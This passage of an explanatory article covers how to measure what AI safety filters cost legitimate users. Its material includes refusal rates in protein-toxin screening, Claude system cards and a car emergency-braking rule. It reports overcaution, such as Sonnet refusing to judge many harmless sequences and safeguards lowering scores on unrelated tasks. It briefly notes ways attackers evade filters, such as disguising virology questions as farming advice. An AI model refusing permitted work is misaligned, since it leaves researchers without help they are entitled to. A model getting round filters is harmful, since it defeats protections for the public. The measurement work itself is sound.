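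All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, and it is easy to miss when they aren't. Ali and colleagues ran 288 legitimate plans through their software, and it refused none. If the plans count as 288 independent trials, this result rules out refusal rates above 1.03%. But 280 of the plans came from one template, for switching off a single gene, and differed only in the gene's name. Seven more came from a second template and differed only in the length of the DNA to delete, and the last was a plan for a mouse model of a disease. If the three templates are the independent trials, the result rules out only rates above 63%.

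Ali and colleagues publish both limits and claim no guarantee for real use. The true uncertainty is probably between the two, since changing the gene does test something. A developer who generates 1,000 prompts by swapping words in a few sentences has the same problem, despite the large number of prompts.

### Running each input twice

The next step is to run every test input with the mechanism and without it. Let $b$ be the number of inputs that the system handles well only without the mechanism, and $c$ the number it handles well only with it. Over $n$ inputs, the loss and its standard error are

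$$\text{loss} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the base system handles 800 of 1,000 requests well and the protected system handles 750, with 60 handled well only by the base system ($b = 60$) and 10 only by the protected system ($c = 10$). The loss is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 6.6. If developers had tested the two systems on separate sets of 1,000 requests and got the same success rates, the interval would run from 1.3 to 8.7. They would need about five times as many requests to match the precision of the paired test, which matters a lot when a group's requests are scarce.

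Some of the differences will be chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Running the base system twice shows how many answers change by chance alone.

Developers can usually run a system without its safety mechanism, but outsiders often can't. A company can let its model finish answering a test request that the filter flagged, without showing anyone the answer. It can also keep a copy of the model from before refusal training. For physical systems, a simulator can replay the same scene. The survey of monitors describes an emergency brake that relies on a simple laser sensor. The laser can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which slowing slightly is enough. A brake that stopped for both would make the car much less useful, and replaying ordinary traffic with and without the brake would measure the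 loss.

### What to put in the report

These hypothetical results for a chatbot's filter show why the worst group belongs beside the average.

| Group | Share of traffic | Requests tested | Handled well without filter | Handled well with filter | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 99.8% | 2,000 | 90.0% | 89.6% | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) |
| Nurses | 0.1% | 400 | 90.0% | 87.0% | 3.0 (1.1 to 4.9) |
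| Malware analysts | 0.1% | 400 | 85.0% | 63.0% | 22.0 (17.8 to 26.2) |
| Weighted average | 100% | | 90.0% | 89.6% | 0.4 |

The table is of little use unless it also states how much protection the filter gave when developers measured the losses, for instance that it stopped 95% of a named set of attacks. Otherwise a company could report no losses by switching the filter off. Readers also need to know whether the attackers knew about the filter, because a defence can look far stronger against attackers who don't know about it.

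Evaluators should measure protection on the whole system, including any fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A test of Fable's answers alone would have missed those attacks.

Reports should also state the denominator of each rate, such as sessions for the figure of under 5% in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Missing answers can change the denominator. In one of Ali and colleagues' tests, the model DeepSeek-v4-flash wrongly flagged 12 of 100 harmless protein sequences, but the researchers captured no answer for about a third of the 100. The false-positive rate was therefore 12% of all the sequences or 18% of those with an answer.

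Finally, evaluators should report what happened to each affected input. A refusal, a partial refusal, a weaker model's answer and a silently altered photograph do different amounts of harm, and adding them together hides those differences. For example, Ali and colleagues' count of zero refusals excludes plans that the software flagged for review. The software holds flagged plans from unverified users, so a researcher could be stuck without ever receiving a refusal.

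Results also go out of date. A company can adjust its filter without changing the model's name, so each figure needs a test date. Ali and colleagues found a detection rate of 0% in an earlier test of DeepSeek's model and, in a later test, 78% among the toxins for which they captured an answer. They attribute such differences to changes between versions of the models.

### Screening protein sequences

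Ali and colleagues' main comparison shows how much the results depend on the way researchers count refusals. They gave three Claude models 844 protein sequences and asked whether to allow, flag or refuse each one. Of the sequences, 482 were toxins chosen as safe stand-ins for more dangerous ones, and 362 were harmless.

Two of the models often declined to judge a sequence, so the researchers calculated the results twice. They first left out every sequence that a model declined to judge, then counted each refusal as a warning that the sequence was dangerous.

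| Result | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to judge, toxins | 82.8% | 76.3% | 0% |
| Declined to judge, harmless sequences | 37.6% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Toxins detected, refusals left out | 2.4% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Toxins detected, refusals counted as warnings | 83.2% | 83.0% | 0% |
| False positives, refusals left out | 0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| False positives, refusals counted as warnings | 37.6% | 8.0% | 0.3% |

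Counting refusals, rather than leaving them out, changes Sonnet's detection rate by a factor of about 35 and Opus's by a factor of three. Sonnet refused to judge 136 of the 362 harmless sequences, an inconvenience to legitimate researchers that disappears from the results if refusals are left out. It flagged only two of the 83 toxins it did judge, so it looks like a fairly good detector only if refusals are counted.

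Which result is right depends on what the surrounding software does after a refusal. If the software stops the work, a refusal has the same effect as a warning, so the second way of counting is correct for both protection and cost. If it lets the sequence through unless the model flags it, Sonnet catches only 2 of the 482 toxins, or 0.4%. Ali and colleagues count refusals, missing responses, technical failures and verdicts separately, so readers can calculate the result for their own system.

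Haiku's results show why a low refusal rate means little by itself. It gave a verdict on every sequence but allowed all 482 toxins, often describing them as defensins or antimicrobial peptides, proteins that help fight infection. This was a reasonable guess about their structure, since many of the toxins fold like defensins, but that similarity doesn't make them safe. Haiku's one false positive was a harmless sequence containing the letters B and Z, which it rejected as invalid even though they are standard codes for uncertain parts of a protein.

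A fair comparison between two mechanisms holds one kind of error fixed. Ali and colleagues also tested a classifier built on a specialised protein model. When they set it to match Opus's false positive rate of 8.0%, counting refusals, it caught 98.8% of the toxins, compared with 83.0% for Opus. So on these sequences, most of the toxins Opus missed could have been caught without wrongly flagging more legitimate sequences. However, the researchers' released software uses a different classifier, so this result doesn't show how well that software performs.

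At stricter settings, the test had too few harmless sequences to give a precise estimate. With 362 of them, the false-positive rate could change only in steps of about 0.28 percentage points. At the setting with a false-positive rate nearest to 1%, four harmless sequences scored above the threshold. The classifier caught 72% of the toxins at that setting, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 89%. Adding more toxins to the test would not have helped much, because the uncertainty came mainly from the scores of those few harmless sequences.

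### What AI companies publish

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, and the cards discuss both harmful requests and over-refusal. Anthropic says in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that the model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more harmless ones. This is useful because it reports the improvement and the drawback together for one kind of user.

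The summary in the Claude Opus 5 card is less specific. In it, Anthropic describes the model's over-refusal rate on benign requests as among the lowest of any recent model. Someone who defends computer systems can't tell from that whether the model will refuse their work. Both cards also compare one model with another, so some of the difference may come from changes unrelated to safety training.

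Pairs of Fable and Mythos models allow a better comparison because the two differ only in their safeguards, including the pair in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). According to paddo, Anthropic put both models in one table of benchmark results for the first time and explained in a footnote why their scores differed. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. In paddo's view, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

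This is close to the procedure a good report would follow, but it has two gaps. Mythos also has safeguards, so the difference measures only the performance lost to Fable's additional ones. The 5.1 points is also an average over one benchmark, so readers would need a breakdown by task type to see where performance drops.

The comparison also reduces guesswork for users. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought Anthropic had made the model worse. According to paddo, an outside tester took a day to establish that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

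Outsiders with approved access to Mythos can now do some of this work. A hospital, for example, could run its staff's questions through both models and publish the difference, if Anthropic's terms allow it. Testers without that access can at least publish scores with and without the fallback, as Vals AI did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis used a single blended score, which reflects what a user with the fallback gets but doesn't show how often Fable itself answered.

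### False-activation tests for cars

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires tests for false positives as well as tests of whether the brakes work. In two false-positive tests, a car drives at 80 km/h in a situation that gives it no reason to brake. In one, it drives towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, of the kind that road crews use to cover a trench. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart.

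Testers run both scenarios with and without the driver braking. The car fails if the automatic system raises its peak deceleration at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) above what the driver's braking alone would produce. This paired comparison is much like the one for chatbots, with manual braking as the base system.

The limit permits some needless braking. A car could add slightly less than 0.25 g of braking for one second and still pass, even though it would lose almost 9 km/h and the driver would certainly notice.

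The rule checks for false alarms in far fewer conditions than for missed ones. The tests with another vehicle ahead cover speeds from 10 to 100 km/h, and some of the pedestrian tests take place in darkness. Both false-activation tests use a single speed in daylight. The general test conditions also exclude rain, fog, rough roads, driving towards a low sun, and passing under bridges or overhead signs. A car that braked for every bridge shadow could therefore comply. The two false-activation tests check known triggers well, but they don't estimate how often a car will brake needlessly on real roads.

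This rule makes needless braking matter more because it bars manufacturers from providing a control that turns the system off, except in a few cases such as police vehicles and towing.

In the 2024 final rule, NHTSA also discussed two alternatives to these tests. Manufacturers could have documented how they develop their systems, or cars could have stored data about each activation. Stored data would be especially useful for rare situations, since it could reveal a trigger that nobody thought to test.

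The rule applies to most new cars built from 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, with small manufacturers given until September 2032. The proposal isn't final, and the public will have 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected, and that preliminary tests of 2025 models found difficulties at high speed and in low light, both of which are failures to brake enough.

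The rule also faces a court challenge. As Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains, the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule, and the 2029 deadline stayed in place.

### Limits of measurement

Developers can't sample a group they haven't thought of. Ali and colleagues tested 288 plans, all with fixed wording. Elsewhere, they found that their software wrongly refused some plans because of how people phrased them. They fixed two such errors, neither of which the 288 plans could have revealed.

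Reviewing a random sample of blocked requests helps find groups missing from the list, because badly served groups are over-represented among them. In the earlier example of a million legitimate requests, specialists sent 0.1% of the traffic but 260 of the 1,259 requests the filter blocked. A random sample of 100 blocked requests would include about 21 of theirs, and reviewers would soon notice the pattern. They could then add the group to the list and measure its rate. This method can't find people who stopped using the product, or damage that leaves no block to review, such as a denoiser's changes to a photograph.

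People will also disagree about which requests are legitimate, as Anthropic and a virologist would over dual-use research. A report can accommodate both views by giving separate block rates for agreed and disputed requests. Suppose reviewers agree that 120 of 200 virology requests are harmless and disagree about the other 80, and the filter blocks 12 of the first set and 60 of the second. Reporting rates of 10% and 75%, rather than a pooled 36%, shows how much of the loss comes from the classifier's mistakes and how much from the company's policy.

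Publishing detailed test results can help attackers. Someone who learns that a filter blocks 40% of virology requests but 2% of agricultural ones may try to disguise a virology question as farming advice. Exact prompts and thresholds would help them more. Published prompts can also end up in training data, which makes later test results look better than they should. A company can publish rates for broad groups and let an independent tester check the rest in private.

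Researchers can share some work openly without releasing dangerous material. Ali and colleagues published numerical summaries of their protein sequences, along with the labels and the code. Anyone can use this release, which contains no sequences, to recalculate the classifier's 72% detection rate.

The last limit is mathematical, and no amount of testing removes it. In symbols, the average guarantee of conformal prediction is that its set of answers $C(X)$ for an input $X$ contains the true answer $Y$ with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$:

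$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

A patient would rather have this guarantee for her own case, whatever its features $x$ are:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that no method can provide the second guarantee exactly without assumptions about the data. When the features vary continuously, no two cases are exactly alike, so past data include no one exactly like this patient. Learning from similar patients requires assuming that similar cases tend to have similar outcomes. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), a method that provided the guarantee without assumptions would have to give trivial answers, such as a range wide enough to include almost anything. Similarly,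 a filter that guaranteed every individual a low risk of being wrongly blocked, without assumptions about the requests, would presumably have to let nearly everything through.

Barber and colleagues therefore look for useful guarantees between an average over everyone and a promise to each individual. One possibility is to guarantee a low error rate for every group above a certain size, including groups that nobody has named. A low enough overall false-positive rate would ensure this, but it would have to be 0.001% to keep the rate at or below 1% for every group that sends at least one in 1,000 legitimate requests. That is a fiftieth of the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's weapons filter flagged in December 2025. It is much easier to name a group, collect 300 of its requests and measure the filter's error rate on them.
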